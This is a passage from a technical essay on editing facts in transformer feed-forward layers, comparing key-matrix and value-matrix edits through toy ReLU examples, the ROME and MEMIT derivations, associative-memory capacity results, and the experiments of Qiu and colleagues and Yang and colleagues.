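The key edit moves each key $k_i$ by a multiple $a_i x$ of the input $x$, so its coefficient at another input $x'$ becomes $f(k_i \cdot x' + a_i \, x \cdot x')$. If $x$ and $x'$ are orthogonal, the edit has no effect on $x'$, no matter how large the change to the keys.

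### Neither kind of edit is always more local

The small layer from the first section has keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, values $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a ReLU activation. It maps the input $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and the input $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. Suppose an edit must shift the output for the input $(1,0)$ by $(-1,1)$, the direction from "Paris" to "Seattle" in the three-token vocabulary.

- **Value edit.** Both coefficients are 1, so each value moves by $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The values become $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5)$, which add up to the required $(0,2)$. At $(0,1)$ only the first cell is active, and the output changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$.
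- **Key edit.** The first key moves to $(0,1)$ and the second to $(2,-1)$. The coefficients at $(1,0)$ become 0 and 2, which also gives $(0,2)$. The two inputs are orthogonal, so the output at $(0,1)$ is still $(1,0)$.

When the output at $(0,1)$ is projected onto the vocabulary by itself, it favours "Paris" before the value edit and gives all three tokens the same score afterwards. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test for this kind of damage.

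Now let the keys be $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, with the same values as before, and shift the output at $(2,1)$ by $(2,0)$. Only the first cell is active there, with a coefficient of 1. At $(1,2)$ only the second cell is active, and the output is $(0,1)$.

- **Value edit.** The first value changes from $(1,0)$ to $(3,0)$. The first cell is inactive at $(1,2)$, so nothing changes there.
- **Key edit.** The first key has to gain 2 in its inner product with $(2,1)$. It moves by $0.4 \times (2,1)$ to $(1.8, -0.6)$. Its inner product with $(1,2)$ rises from −1 to 0.6, the cell becomes active, and the output there changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0.6, 1)$.

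The first-order formula does not predict this second leak, because the two inputs had no active cell in common before the edit. The leak occurs because the step was large enough to activate the cell at $(1,2)$. A shift of up to 1.25 would have left it inactive.

In a ReLU layer, an infinitesimal key step can affect another input only through cells that are active on both inputs, and then the value step affects it too. Either step can have the larger effect. In the same layer, the input $(2, 1.5)$ activates the first cell with a coefficient of 0.5. If an edit shifts the output by 2 at $(2,1)$, the output at $(2,1.5)$ changes by 1 with the value edit and by 2.2 with the key edit.

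A very wide ReLU layer with random weights is a useful reference point for what to expect without special structure. If two inputs have the same length and an angle $\theta$ between them, the standard integrals for random ReLU units give the fraction of a small edit at $x$ that reappears at $x'$:

$$\text{value: } \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi} \qquad \text{key: } \frac{(\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

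| Angle between the inputs | Value edit | Key edit |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.11 | −0.17 |

For angles $\theta$ up to 90°, the value edit spreads further by $\sin\theta/\pi$, because ReLU coefficients are never negative and so even unrelated inputs have overlapping activation vectors. This gives some reason to expect key edits to be more local, and they had higher measured specificity in five of the six comparisons by Qiu and colleagues. But trained layers are neither random nor very wide, and the small examples show that particular keys can make the value edit more local.

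The proportions derived above do not hold exactly under Adam, which Qiu and colleagues used to train both matrices. Adam rescales the update of each weight separately. At its first step, it moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost the same distance, using only the gradient's sign, so the value of a barely active cell moves about as far as that of a strongly active one. Katz and colleagues restrict their analysis to plain gradient descent for a similar reason.

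### ROME's solution for one fact

Gradient descent protects other inputs only if the loss includes them, whereas ROME builds that protection into an equation. Let $W$ be the transpose of the second matrix, so that its columns are the values and $Wk$ is the layer's output for an activation vector $k$. The vector $k_*$ is the activation vector at the end of the subject's name (not a row of weights), and $v_*$ is the output that would produce the new answer.

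Collect the activation vectors of many other texts as the columns of a matrix $A$, and the outputs that belong to them as the columns of $M$. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best linear fit between the two, the matrix that minimises $\lVert WA - M \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative of this squared error to zero gives

$$W A A^{\top} = M A^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should fit the same pairs as well as possible while satisfying $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$ exactly. A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry per output dimension, adds this condition to the minimisation, and the equation becomes

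$$\hat{W} A A^{\top} = M A^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $M$. With $C = AA^{\top}$, which must be invertible, this leaves

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda \, (C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

Substituting $\hat{W}$ into the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives the formula for $\Lambda$. The update is the product of one column and one row, which is why the method's name includes "rank-one". Computing it doesn't require a list of the facts that the matrix already stores, because the old texts enter only through $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate once from a sample of Wikipedia.

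At another activation vector $k'$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - W k_*) \, \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k'}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix, this equals the side effect of the gradient value edit. In general, $C^{-1}$ shifts the update away from combinations of cells that ordinary text often activates.

The first numerical case shows how much this can help. Suppose the sample contains the input $(0,1)$ nine times and $(1,0)$ once. Their activation vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so

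$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} k_* = C^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the second value changes, from $(0,1)$ to $(-1,2)$. The output at $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,2)$, as required, and the output at $(0,1)$ remains $(1,0)$. So the earlier leak came from the gradient step, not from value edits in general. A real layer must handle far more distinct activation vectors than it has cells, so no update can leave the outputs for all of them unchanged. Using $C$ only makes the changes smaller on typical text.

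The closed form also covers only the last stage of ROME. To obtain $k_*$, Meng and colleagues put each of 50 random token sequences, 2 to 10 tokens long, in front of the subject and average the resulting activation vectors. To obtain $v_*$, they run gradient descent on the output vector, with all the weights fixed, until the model predicts the new object. A second term in the loss penalises changes to what the model predicts after "{subject} is a".

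That penalty is necessary because $k_*$ contains no information about the relation. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so for a prompt that begins with "The Eiffel Tower", the activation vector at "Tower" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the location or the architect. ROME changes the layer's output in both cases. The search must therefore find a $v_*$ that later layers turn into "Seattle" when the prompt is about the location, without changing the answer when it is about the architect.

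### MEMIT's solution for many facts

MEMIT drops the exact condition and treats new facts as further pairs to fit. Let the columns of $A_1$ be the activation vectors for the new facts, and those of $M_1$ the desired outputs. Meng and colleagues minimise the squared error over old and new pairs together. Let $C_0$ be the $AA^{\top}$ of the old pairs, and let $R = M_1 - WA_1$ be the gap between desired and current outputs. The same subtraction as before gives the update

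$$\Delta = R A_1^{\top} \left( C_0 + A_1 A_1^{\top} \right)^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective. Both preserve old outputs and memorise new ones, but ROME enforces the new output as an equality, while MEMIT balances the two goals by least squares. For a single fact, with $s = k_*^{\top} C_0^{-1} k_*$, ROME moves the output all the way to its target, and MEMIT moves it a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way. In the small layer, with the same $C$ as before, $s$ equals 1, so MEMIT would move the output at $(1,0)$ only halfway, to $(0.5, 1.5)$.

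The balance between preserving old outputs and storing new facts depends on how $C_0$ is scaled. Meng and colleagues set $C_0$ to the average of $kk^{\top}$ over a text sample, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. A larger $\lambda$ gives the old outputs more weight.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" spreads each edit across several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The method first finds a target for the residual stream at layer 8 for each fact. Each layer then closes part of the remaining gap to that target. Layer 3 closes one sixth of it, layer 4 closes one fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. The method reruns the model after editing each layer, because each edit changes the activation vectors in all later layers.

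None of this guarantees that an edit will work outside the fitted pairs. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated ROME and MEMIT edits begin to affect other facts.

### Why keys do not have the same solution

ROME's derivation works because the output is linear in the values. The squared error is then a quadratic function of the second matrix, its derivative is linear, and solving one matrix equation gives the minimum. The keys, however, are inside the nonlinear function $f$, which is why Qiu and colleagues say they used gradient training instead of MEMIT's method.

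A single cell is enough to show the problem. Let the inputs be the numbers 1 and −1, let the value be 1, and let the desired output be 1 in both cases. With ReLU and a key $k$, the squared error is

$$(\mathrm{ReLU}(k) - 1)^2 + (\mathrm{ReLU}(-k) - 1)^2$$

The error has minima at $k = 1$ and $k = -1$, where it equals 1. Halfway between them, at $k = 0$, the error is 2. In a linear least-squares problem, the midpoint between two best solutions is always another best solution, so no linear least-squares equation can describe this cell.

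This obstacle is limited, because the first matrix is itself a linear map from the input to the inner products $k_i \cdot x$, and $f$ acts on them only afterwards. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) starts from the observation that any linear map can serve as an associative memory, and applies ROME's update to several matrices of Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. An editor could likewise choose target inner products for the Eiffel Tower prompt and solve for keys that produce them.

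But that solution would limit changes in the inner products before ReLU, while the layer's output depends on their values after ReLU. It would treat a change from −5 to −3 as large, although ReLU turns both into zero, and a change from −0.1 to 0.1 as small, although it activates a cell. The editor would also have to choose among many sets of coefficients that produce the same output.

Gated layers are another partial exception. With the gate matrix fixed, the output is linear in the up matrix, so a least-squares solution exists for the keys in that matrix. However, each output dimension depends on every up row, so all the entries of the up matrix must be solved for together. In a layer with $d = 1024$ and $d_m = 4096$, that is about 4.2 million unknowns. The values can be solved for separately for each output dimension, using the same 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $C$ each time.

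### How many associations fit

Every edit so far adds something to a matrix that already stores other associations. The matrix's capacity is how many associations it can store before they interfere with each other too much for correct recall. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) study this capacity in an idealised setting in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. Each of $N$ inputs has a random vector $e_x$ of length one, and each possible answer has a random vector $u_y$. The memory succeeds if, for every input, the correct answer's vector has the largest inner product with the output.

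A single $d \times d$ matrix can store associations as a sum of outer products, one $u_y e_x^{\top}$ per association. When the matrix receives $e_x$, the correct answer gets a score of about 1. Each other stored pair adds random noise of about $1/d$ to an incorrect answer's score, so $N$ pairs add about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The correct answer therefore scores highest until $N$ approaches $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Exactly orthogonal input vectors would limit the matrix to $d$ associations, so allowing a little interference among all the stored pairs increases its capacity.

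Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, determine the logarithmic factor for random Gaussian vectors with a distinct answer for each input. The correct answer has to beat the largest of about $N$ noisy rivals, and that largest one is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ times the typical noise. Setting it equal to 1 gives

$$d^2 = 2N \log N$$

They prove that this limit is sharp in large dimensions, meaning that some matrix retrieves every association if there are noticeably more weights, but none does if there are noticeably fewer. For $d = 1024$, the formula gives about 49,000 associations, or one for every 22 weights. The plain sum of outer products is less efficient, and their proof guarantees success for it only above $8N \log N$ weights.

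A feed-forward layer with $m$ cells has $2md$ weights, and Nichani and colleagues prove that it can store a number of associations proportional to $md$, again up to logarithmic factors. In their sketch of the proof the keys are random and the values hold everything:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_x h(k_i \cdot e_x)\, u_{y(x)}$$

where $h$ is a particular polynomial and $y(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. The full proof does the reverse. It keeps the values random and writes the associations into small changes of random keys:

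$$\Delta k_i \propto \sum_x h(k_i \cdot e_x)\,(v_i \cdot u_{y(x)})\, e_x$$

These expressions closely resemble the two gradient steps. If the desired direction $-g$ is the answer's vector $u_y$, the first is a sum of shifts, with $h$ in place of the coefficient, and the second is a sum of imprints, with $h$ in place of the slope. Up to logarithmic factors, then, capacity is no reason to think that a feed-forward layer can store facts only in its second matrix. But the key construction counts only the output that the key changes add, and an editor working on a trained model also has to overcome the output that the layer already produces.

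The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The input and answer vectors are random and fixed, so no two subjects are systematically alike.
- The nonlinear function is a polynomial of sufficiently high degree, with every term present in a certain expansion. ReLU and GELU are not polynomials.
- The dimension $d$ is at least some fixed power of $N$, and the logarithmic factor can involve a high power.
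- The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that language-model training finds them.

Their experiments relax the assumption about the nonlinear function. They trained small ReLU layers on random vectors and found that the size of the largest set each layer could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to $md$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The assumption of random vectors is more serious for editing, because it leaves out close neighbours such as the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower.

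In the same paper, Nichani and colleagues study a one-layer transformer that must pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens and return the answer. The transformer can reach perfect accuracy with enough feed-forward weights, or with no feed-forward layer if the attention layer is large enough. In experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, they found that attention weights could be replaced with feed-forward weights, or the reverse, with accuracy staying nearly perfect as long as the attention layer remained large enough to find the subject and relation.

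## Experiments that edit the same facts through keys and through values

A feed-forward layer can in principle store a new fact in either its key matrix or its value matrix, so finding out which is better to edit in a trained model takes an experiment. The simplest design edits the same facts once through the keys and once through the values, and keeps everything else the same. Qiu and colleagues did this in February 2024 and concluded that key edits generally work better. Yang, Tang and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), fine-tuned many parts of newer models and mostly chose values.

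### Training one matrix at a time

Qiu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Both have plain feed-forward layers with two matrices. In each run, they used gradient training to update only the first or only the second matrix in the selected layers. Both kinds of run used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.5. They took the data processing and evaluation code from MEMIT.

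The experiments changed one fact at a time in both models, and also ten at a time in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J ran out of memory with several CounterFact edits at once. The results are averages over 20,877 runs for CounterFact and 19,086 for zsRE. All figures except the times are percentages.

| Model and task | Edited side | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
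| GPT-J, 1 CounterFact edit | Values | 100.00 | 98.18 | 6.04 | 16.15 | 0.79 |
| | Keys | 100.00 | 98.44 | 28.89 | 54.77 | 0.83 |
| GPT-J, 1 zsRE edit | Values | 99.11 | 56.32 | 21.81 | 40.71 | 83.12 |
| | Keys | 98.57 | 69.19 | 24.64 | 46.02 | 12.63 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1 CounterFact edit | Values | 100.00 | 71.02 | 68.33 | 77.49 | 1.21 |
| | Keys | 100.00 | 83.78 | 66.16 | 80.97 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 XL, 10 CounterFact edits | Values | 100.00 | 45.50 | 66.74 | 63.88 | 49.92 |
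| | Keys | 100.00 | 57.14 | 73.48 | 72.97 | 9.49 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1 zsRE edit | Values | 99.89 | 57.86 | 24.28 | 43.81 | 1.27 |
| | Keys | 99.89 | 69.90 | 24.75 | 46.35 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 XL, 10 zsRE edits | Values | 99.89 | 98.11 | 19.36 | 41.75 | 0.68 |
| | Keys | 99.89 | 96.94 | 27.80 | 53.29 | 0.71 |

The overall scores for key and value edits differ most for GPT-J on CounterFact. Both edits succeeded on every edited prompt and on about 98% of paraphrases, but they also changed many answers about neighbouring subjects. Specificity fell from about 83% in the unedited model to 28.89% after a key edit and 6.04% after a value edit.

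The harmonic mean turns this one difference into a very large gap in the score:

$$S_{\text{keys}} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{98.44} + \frac{1}{28.89}} = \frac{3}{0.0100 + 0.0102 + 0.0346} \approx 54.77$$

$$S_{\text{values}} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{98.18} + \frac{1}{6.04}} = \frac{3}{0.0100 + 0.0102 + 0.1656} \approx 16.15$$

Ordinary averages would be 75.8 and 68.1. The key edit is clearly better than the value edit, but both do poorly by the benchmark's standard. An edit meant to relocate the Eiffel Tower to Seattle has failed if it also relocates more than half of the other Paris landmarks.

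GPT-2 XL gave a different result on the same task. The key edit worked on more paraphrases than the value edit (83.78% against 71.02%), but its specificity was slightly lower (66.16% against 68.33%). With over 20,000 runs, the standard error of the difference in specificity is at most about half a percentage point, so chance variation between facts does not explain it. The key edit seems to have spread further, both to rewordings it should affect and to neighbours it should not. Its score is still higher because it gained much more on paraphrases than it lost on specificity.

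Editing keys gave better results than editing values on both paraphrase and specificity in four of the six comparisons, but the main gain was not always on the same measure. For single zsRE edits, it was almost entirely in paraphrase. For ten zsRE edits, it was entirely in specificity, and the value edit did slightly better on paraphrases (98.11% against 96.94%). If key edits had one basic advantage, such as disturbing fewer other inputs, one would expect a more consistent pattern.

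The ten-fact zsRE results are also strange because the paraphrase score rose with more edits. In GPT-2 XL, going from one edit to ten raised it from 57.86% to 98.11% for values and from 69.90% to 96.94% for keys. On CounterFact, the same increase lowered the score by about 26 points for both, as one would expect when a matrix has to absorb more changes. Qiu and colleagues do not discuss this difference. Perhaps training on ten questions teaches the model something about the question format that training on one does not, or perhaps the runs differed in length.

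The timings are just as uneven. Value edits took over six times as long as key edits for single zsRE facts in GPT-J (83.12 seconds against 12.63) and over five times as long for ten CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL. The value edit was slightly faster in two other comparisons. Qiu and colleagues take the slow cases as a sign that changing a stored concept is harder than changing when the model uses it. However, the value edit for one fact in GPT-J took under a second on CounterFact and over a minute on zsRE, so the dataset affected the time far more than the choice of matrix. Step counts would be more informative than seconds, but the paper does not give them.

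### How fair the comparison is

The equal learning rates look like a fair control, but they do not make the two edits equally large. Because Adam's first step moves each weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate $\eta$, it has the following effects for a single token position (leaving out weight decay):

$$\text{keys: each inner product } k_i \cdot x \text{ changes by } \pm\eta \sum_j |x_j|$$

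$$\text{values: each output entry changes by } \pm\eta \sum_i |c_i|$$

The size of a key step therefore depends on the size of the layer's input, while the size of a value step depends on how active the layer's cells are. In the toy layer from the earlier examples, with keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and values $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the input $(1,0)$ gives coefficients of 1 and 1. If the edit has to move the output along $(-1,1)$, a value step moves it by $(-2\eta, 2\eta)$ and a key step by only $(-\eta, \eta)$. In a trained model the ratio between these movements could be larger or smaller, and either step could move the output further.

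Both edits reached 100% efficacy on CounterFact, where the new object only has to become more probable than the old one. An edit that barely succeeds therefore scores the same as one that raises the new object's probability to 99.9%, although the second will probably do more damage to neighbouring facts. Edits that finish in under a second probably took few steps, so one oversized step could make a real difference. A better design would tune the learning rate separately for key edits and value edits, then compare specificity at equal paraphrase scores or at equal probabilities of the new object.

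The weight decay is also a problem. It pulls weights towards zero rather than their original values, so it doesn't help preserve the model's other answers. In the usual implementation of Adam, a decay of 0.5 adds half of each weight to that weight's gradient before the rescaling. For a weight of 0.02, this adds 0.01 to the gradient. If the edit's gradient for that weight is smaller than 0.01, the weight shrinks by about 0.0005, or 2.5%, in the first step, even if it has nothing to do with the fact. In implementations that apply the decay separately, the decay would shrink each weight by only 0.025% per step. Qiu and colleagues do not say which version they used, and the decay may have affected the two matrices differently.

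The training loss has no term that protects other facts. Earlier results for value edits show how much such protection can matter. In the ROME experiments on GPT-J, fine-tuning with a cap on the change to each weight had a specificity of 78.6%, against 10.3% without the cap, though the capped variant edited a different layer and worked on only 47.9% of paraphrases. ROME itself reached a specificity of 78.9% and a paraphrase score of 99.1%. On CounterFact, the capped variant scored 68.7 overall and ROME scored 91.5, both well above the unprotected key edit's 54.77. The test samples differ, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The best known value edits are therefore much better than the best key edit in this experiment. The experiment can compare keys and values only under one particular and rather damaging way of training.

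Results vary a lot even among plain value edits. The fine-tuning baseline in the ROME experiments and the value edit of Qiu and colleagues both trained the second matrix of GPT-2 XL with Adam at the same learning rate. The baseline had a paraphrase score of 87.9% and a specificity of 40.4%, while the later edit had a paraphrase score of 71.02% and a specificity of 68.33%. These differences are larger than any between key and value edits in the same model and task. The ROME baseline edited layer 1 and stopped when the loss fell below 0.03, but Qiu and colleagues don't report their layer or stopping rule.

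Qiu and colleagues suggest that they got these results because a key edit only has to change an inner product with the input, while a value edit has to find the right new vector. This is plausible if the model already has values that promote "Seattle". But the gradient gives the value edit a direction to move in, and the output depends linearly on the values, which should make them easier to train than keys. The paper doesn't test the explanation, for example by checking whether the key edit made more use of cells that already promoted the new object.

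This short paper from the ICLR 2024 Tiny Papers track is meant only to offer insight into feed-forward layers, not a better editing method. Its single-fact edits used GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). The result is a useful first measurement, but the paper does not show that it applies to Llama-type models with gated layers, since the LoRA experiments on such a model did not edit single facts.

### Training edit by edit or over all edits

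Most practical uses of editing involve hundreds or thousands of facts, so the order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues looked at the code of earlier fine-tuning editors and found that it usually trains the model on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves on to the next without returning to earlier ones. They call this a depth-first pipeline. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, making several passes (epochs) over the whole set of facts, usually in small batches.

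The comparison used FT-M, an existing editor that trains on all the tokens of the new answer at a location taken from locate-then-edit work. Only the pipeline changed, and the batch size stayed at one. In this experiment, "reliability" means efficacy and "generalization" means the paraphrase score. The model has to write out the answer itself, which is harder than giving the new object a higher probability than the old one.

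| Model and dataset | Reliability, depth-first | Reliability, breadth-first | Generalization, depth-first | Generalization, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 80.0 | 99.9 | 52.6 | 75.1 |
| Mistral 7B, zsRE | 41.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B, CounterFact | 59.7 | 99.9 | 25.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zsRE | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 |
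| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | 67.7 | 99.9 | 25.6 | 35.4 |

To see where the depth-first edits went wrong, Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 zsRE facts for Llama 3 into five groups and edited the groups in order. By the end, the model still gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. The model had learned the early facts and then lost them as later edits changed the same weights. With breadth-first training, the model gave the new answer for at least 97% of each group after five epochs.

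Comparing keys and values with depth-first training measures at least two things at once: how well each matrix learns a fact, and how well it retains that fact while later edits change the same weights. The matrix that learns single facts better could still perform worse after a thousand edits in sequence, because key and value edits spread to other inputs differently.

Training on one example at a time also damages the model more generally. The unedited Llama 3 averages 57.26% on five standard tests, including school mathematics and translation. After FT-M edits on zsRE, the average was 28.30% with the depth-first pipeline and 39.30% with the breadth-first one. Larger batches improved the results further but somewhat reduced generalization. Changing the pipeline alone did not help Mistral, whose average after zsRE edits fell from 18.14% to 15.64%, compared with 44.82% for the unedited model.

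The single-fact experiments of Qiu and colleagues avoid overwriting because each run contains only one edit. But they share the other weakness of depth-first training, repeated steps on one example, which may have harmed the two matrices to different degrees. For the ten-fact runs, the paper does not say whether the model trained on all ten facts together or on one after another.

The breadth-first pipeline needs all the edits at once, or a store of old edits to train on again whenever a new one arrives. Yang and colleagues argue that this is practical because the training takes little time, but it also gives the method an advantage over editors that see each fact only once. Similarly, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) leaves several competing editors out of its main results because they cannot update exactly one fact per step. It tests them separately with their official settings,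 and adds a version of its own method that updates 500 facts per step to match.

### A sweep over layers and modules

After changing the pipeline, Yang and colleagues tested which weights an editor should train. In every layer of the same three models, they compared five options: the entire layer, all of the attention, all three feed-forward matrices, the up matrix alone, and the down matrix alone. Llama 3 has 32 layers, so it required 160 separate experiments. In each experiment, they trained the model on 1,000 zsRE edits and then measured reliability, generalization, and general ability on tests of mathematics, knowledge and translation.

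Reliability was near-perfect at almost every location, including the attention layers, so it hardly helps in choosing between keys and values. It occasionally dropped in certain layers for the larger options, and it was steadiest for the down matrix.

Training an entire layer or the whole feed-forward layer generalized better to paraphrases than training the up or the down matrix alone, but training a single matrix preserved general ability better and more consistently. A separate test of full fine-tuning gives an idea of the size of this trade-off. Training all the weights of Llama 3 on 3,000 zsRE edits gave 87.57% generalization but lowered general ability to 40.44%. In the same software, training one down matrix gave 79.10% generalization and 56.03% general ability.

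The results also depended on which layer was edited. Generalization peaked in the early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General ability also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was higher. A comparison of keys and values in one layer therefore might not hold for other layers.

Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability and chose the down matrix for Llama 3 (layer 22) and Qwen2.5 (layer 6), and all of layer 23 for Mistral. For other models, they recommend a late-layer down matrix by default. Elsewhere they describe both the up and down matrices in late layers as good choices, and they plot the sweep as curves without tabulating the difference between the two. The evidence for editing small modules rather than large ones is much clearer than the evidence for editing values rather than keys.

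### Editing the up matrix alone

The sweep also tests only part of a key edit. Training the up matrix alone leaves each cell's gate term unchanged for the edited prompt. The coefficient is the product of the gate and up terms, so the edit has little effect on cells whose gate is nearly closed. Suppose one cell has a gate inner product of 2 and another has one of −5. Swish maps these to about 1.76 and −0.033, so raising each cell's up inner product by 1 changes its coefficient by that amount. If the second cell holds the value that promotes "Seattle", it would need an up inner product of about −53 to reach the coefficient that the first cell has at an up inner product of 1.

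An edit to the gate row could open the second cell directly, which would be closer to Qiu and colleagues' description of a key edit as making the prompt activate a different stored value. But Yang and colleagues trained the gate matrix only together with the up and down matrices, or as part of a whole layer. Their up condition mostly adjusts the strength of cells that the gate has already selected.

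Comparing up and down is at least fair in size, because both matrices have the same number of weights. Training gate and up together would be the full equivalent of a key edit in GPT-J, but it would double the trainable weights. The sweep suggests that larger modules generalise better but also do more general damage. A complete experiment would probably need four conditions: gate alone, up alone, both together, and down alone.

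### Different results from the same matrix

Yang and colleagues call the combination of breadth-first training, small batches and a chosen location LocFT-BF. In tests with 3,000 edits on three models and three datasets, it had the highest reliability in all nine combinations, beating the next best method by an average of 33.72 percentage points. After 100,000 zsRE edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reliability was 99.80% and general ability had fallen slightly, from 64.84% to 62.54%.

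In Llama 3, LocFT-BF, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all edit values, by changing down matrices. After 3,000 zsRE edits, their reliability was 98.97%, 26.23% and 64.50%, respectively. The training method and the choice of layers thus made a difference of more than 70 points. No comparison of keys and values in Qiu and colleagues' paper shows a gap close to this size.

The prompts used in training also affect the result. LocFT-BF at first generalized poorly to CounterFact paraphrases, scoring 11.77% in Qwen2.5. These paraphrases open with irrelevant sentences, which MEMIT and AlphaEdit handle by adding random text before the prompt during training. When Yang and colleagues added five such prefixes to each edit, LocFT-BF's score rose to 44.90%.

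The training software also affects the results. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments in LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning library that averages the loss over tokens, while their own code averages it over samples. Llama 3's generalization on CounterFact was 33.23% with their code and 71.53% with LlamaFactory, though reliability was about 99% with both. They attribute the difference to low-level details like how the loss is averaged. The 12-point paraphrase advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for key edits therefore looks less secure, since it comes from one set of training choices.

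The same difficulty arises in other editing tasks. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that, for edits that insert longer passages, putting the edit prompts in the model's chat format raised one text-overlap score from 56.34% to 70.60%. A comparison of key edits and value edits can still be fair if both use the same format, but the result may hold only for that format.

### What could explain the disagreement

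The two studies support different practical advice, but they rarely measured the same thing. Qiu and colleagues found their most striking difference on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. Yang and colleagues' sweep has no neighbourhood test, because they deliberately replaced specificity with general ability, which they consider the more rigorous check. After an edit, a model can translate and solve school mathematics as well as before and still wrongly place the Louvre in Seattle. Key edits could therefore be much better at preserving neighbouring facts in Llama 3 too, and the sweep would not have detected it.

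The number of edits may also matter. One CounterFact edit tests how far a single change spreads, while a thousand edits also test how many changes a matrix can hold at once. Yang and colleagues used a version of zsRE with false answers, while the version in the MEMIT code has true ones. Other possible causes are the gated layers, the missing gate condition, the pipeline, the optimiser settings and the choice of layer. Any of these factors could reverse a moderate difference, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

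My best guess is that unprotected value edits do tend to spread further than key edits, and that the difference was larger in the GPT-J result because the learning rate suited the keys better.

The calculation for random ReLU layers predicts such a tendency, but the single CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL do not show it. The easiest way to check would be to use separate learning rates for keys and values.

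A direct test in a current model would use breadth-first training, tune the learning rate for each matrix, and measure both neighbourhood prompts and general ability. *KLOD* (2026), which builds on LocFT-BF, has a suitable design. It tests a new training objective that protects the model's other outputs, while keeping the layer, module, batch size, learning rate, number of epochs and set of edits the same. Fixing the objective and changing the module instead would compare keys and values far more cleanly than existing studies do. Using the protective objective in that comparison would also show whether key edits keep any advantage once value edits have some protection against side effects.

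### Other methods that change first-layer weights

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the editing experiment by Qiu and colleagues. Most new editing methods still change only the second matrix. *DOW-KE* (2026), for example, changes it in several layers at once.

A few methods change the first layer, but never by itself. *EngramEdit* (2026) compares editors on a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. One baseline trains the gate, up and down matrices of these networks together in layer 7, while others edit only the down matrices in that layer. The baselines also use different update rules, so comparing their results could not isolate what the keys contributed.

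*FABLE* (2026) comes closer to a key edit. It first searches for an internal vector, which it calls a key, that would lead the model to the new answer. It then adjusts a range of early layers so that they produce this vector when the model reads the question. As with a key edit, this changes the input to later weights without changing those weights. But the edit covers several layers and is not limited to their first matrices.

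An editor can also add new cells instead of changing existing keys or values. Zhu, Lan and colleagues do this in *Initializing and Retrofitting Key-Value Adaptors for Traceable Model Editing*, inserting new key-value pairs into the feed-forward block. A new cell can have a key that matches the edited prompt and a value that promotes the new answer, so the edit does not have to change a cell that other texts activate. The edit can still affect any other input that activates the new key.

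The only other module-by-module figures come from *POME* (2025), which uses a different kind of edit. It takes a model already fine-tuned on mathematics problems and rebalances the weight changes in one type of matrix, without any further data. In Llama 2 7B, this raised average accuracy on two mathematics tests from 43.3% to 44.7% with the up matrices, 44.4% with the gate matrices and 44.0% with the down matrices. The order was the same in Llama 3 8B, where the down matrices brought no gain on average. These differences are weak evidence about facts because they are small and concern skill at mathematics. However, *POME* did test the gate matrices, which the 2025 sweep left out.

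## Fine-tuning experiments that train one matrix and freeze the other

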